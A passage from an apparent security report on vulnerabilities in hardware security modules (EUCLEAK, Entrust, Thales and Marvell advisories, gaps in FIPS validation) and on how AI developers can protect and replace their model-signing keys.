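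One step of ECDSA signing in Infineon's library took slightly different amounts of time depending on k, the secret number generated for each signature. In *EUCLEAK*, Roche (2024) observed those differences by measuring the chip's electromagnetic emissions and used them to recover the private key.

Yubico's *Security Advisory YSA-2024-03* (2024) lists as affected the YubiKey 5 series before version 5.7 and two HSMs, the YubiHSM 2 and YubiHSM 2 FIPS, before version 2.4.0. The YubiHSM 2 is a small USB device that a small AI company might use for a signing key. Owners cannot update its firmware, so they have to buy a new one. They should also generate a new key on it, because transferring the old key would not help if somebody had already recovered it by measuring the old device. The flaw does not affect RSA keys, but Sigstore's tool doesn't accept those from an HSM.

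The attack requires physical access to the device, expensive equipment and considerable skill. NinjaLab, Roche's company, therefore advises people to keep using affected YubiKeys to log in, since they still protect against phishing. A signing key that thousands of customers trust is a more attractive target than one person's login, so its owner has more reason to replace an affected device.

### Vendor advisories up to 2026

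Entrust issued its own warning in 2025 after testers found a way into its nShield Connect XC, a network appliance with an HSM card inside, through a USB port on the front. According to Entrust's *Understanding the nShield Connect Appliance Security Advisory, published August 28, 2025* (2025), the testers did not reach the card or its keys, the attack requires physical access, and no customer has reported an attack. The company released an update that blocks the USB route.

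INCIBE's *CVE-2025-59703* (2025), an entry from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a related flaw that could let someone with physical access open several nShield appliances without leaving visible signs. It rates the flaw 9.1 out of 10. An intact tamper seal therefore no longer proves that nobody has opened the appliance. This does not contradict Entrust's claim that the keys are safe, because the HSM card has its own protection.

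Thales TCT, Thales's US subsidiary for government customers, has also issued patches. One in December 2025 changed the settings for SSH, a remote login protocol, on its networked Luna T-Series HSMs, according to *Luna T-Series Hardware Security Module Patch Releases December 2025* (2025). The company released new firmware for every T-Series model in August 2026.

Marvell's HSMs matter because many clouds have used them. ABI Research's *Marvell Releases LiquidSecurity 2 HSM* lists the previous generation in services from AWS, Google, Microsoft, Oracle and Alibaba, including AWS KMS. Marvell's *Security Advisory* (2022) warned that these HSMs could be subject to a long-known weakness in RSA. To save time, a device calculates an RSA signature in two halves, one for each secret prime. If a hardware error spoils one half, anyone who sees the faulty signature may be able to work out a prime from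 it. To prevent this, Marvell updated its firmware to check each signature before releasing it.

In 2026, this was still the only advisory that Marvell listed for its security products. That could mean the products have few flaws or that few outsiders have looked for them. Customers of a cloud KMS have to rely on the cloud company to install HSM firmware.

### What FIPS validation tests

Certification did not prevent these failures. According to 808bits, flaws including ROCA and EUCLEAK shipped in FIPS-validated modules. For certification, laboratories check that a module implements approved algorithms correctly, tests itself when it starts, can erase its keys and, at the higher levels, resists physical tampering.

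A weak key can pass much of this testing. The keys affected by ROCA were made from valid primes and signed and decrypted correctly, so finding the flaw required examining how the library chose those primes. EUCLEAK is harder for the certifiers to excuse, because the affected chips had also undergone evaluation under Common Criteria, a separate international scheme whose highest levels include attempts to extract keys by physical measurement. The evaluators missed the leak even though they had looked for leaks of this kind.

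FIPS self-tests can introduce flaws, and 808bits describes a certified YubiKey that was weaker than the consumer version for this reason.

Each certificate covers only one version, so installing a security patch may leave an HSM uncertified until a laboratory has validated the new version. An owner with government customers may be tempted to delay the patch. With a flaw like the one Ledger found, which let an intruder take every key without logging in, a delay would keep the HSM certified but leave its keys open to theft.

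### How much the required access matters

HSM manufacturers reply that such attacks need privileged or physical access, and that thieves have easier methods. Recent thefts mostly support this argument. Codefinger used stolen cloud credentials, and the malware that exposed OpenAI's certificates came through open-source packages. In October 2026, attackers stole the key that the hardware wallet maker Keystone uses to prove its devices are genuine. They got it through a website breach, not by breaking into a chip, according to The Hacker News' *Keystone to Destroy 18,835 Hardware Wallets After Hackers Steal Device Verification Key* (2026).

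This argument works for EUCLEAK and the Entrust flaws, at least for a developer whose HSMs are in a guarded room. It is weak for the 2019 attack, because the main reason to buy an HSM is to keep keys safe when an attacker takes over a server. It does not apply to ROCA or eMudhra's keys, which an attacker could break from anywhere. A developer should still put more effort into securing its logins and release servers than into defending against exotic attacks, but it can't assume that a key is safe just because it has never left the device.

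### Defences and replacement

The first defence is to limit each key to one purpose. A model-signing key only needs permission to sign, and the key that wraps its backup should never decrypt data. The 2019 attack is another reason to let only the signing service connect to the HSM, since any machine that could send it requests could have been used in the attack, even without a PIN. Ledger's researchers found that installing a custom module on the HSM blocked almost all the flaws.

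New keys need testing before anyone relies on them. The developer can run the ROCA check, look for very small private numbers, and confirm that the public key in the certificate matches the one the HSM output when it generated the key. These tests take seconds and use only public information, so someone outside the key ceremony can repeat them.

Generating keys on different hardware limits the damage from a flaw that testing misses. A publisher could sign each model with two keys from unrelated HSMs, and customers' software could require both signatures. A thief would then need to break both devices. Buying different brands does not guarantee that the HSMs are unrelated, because several brands' tokens contained Infineon's code and two cloud services may both run on Marvell's modules. A bug in the publisher's own script could also produce weak keys on both HSMs.

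Finally, the developer should know in advance how it would replace every key. It needs a list of which device and firmware version made each one, a spare HSM of a different design, and a way to reach customers. Greig quotes Brian Fox, co-founder of the security company Sonatype, as warning that dozens of products carry their own lists of trusted certificates and that most organisations do not know where those lists are. eMudhra's weak certificates would not have expired until 2040. Ten days after the problem became public, Cloudflare's *4 real?* (2026) reported that part of the internet was still exposed.

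The plan may have to cover changing the algorithm as well as the device. *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?* (Petersson, 2026) reports that Bruce Schneier read new NSA guidance as a sign that someone had broken elliptic-curve cryptography, though "almost certainly not" in a way that exposes working systems. Schneier later added that a reliable source had told him P-256 was broken, without giving details. Petersson advises treating P-256 as suspect and moving away from it in an orderly way. A publisher that keeps its key in an HSM and signs with version 1.1.1 of Sigstore's tool can switch only to two larger elliptic curves, which may not help if the break affects elliptic curves in general.
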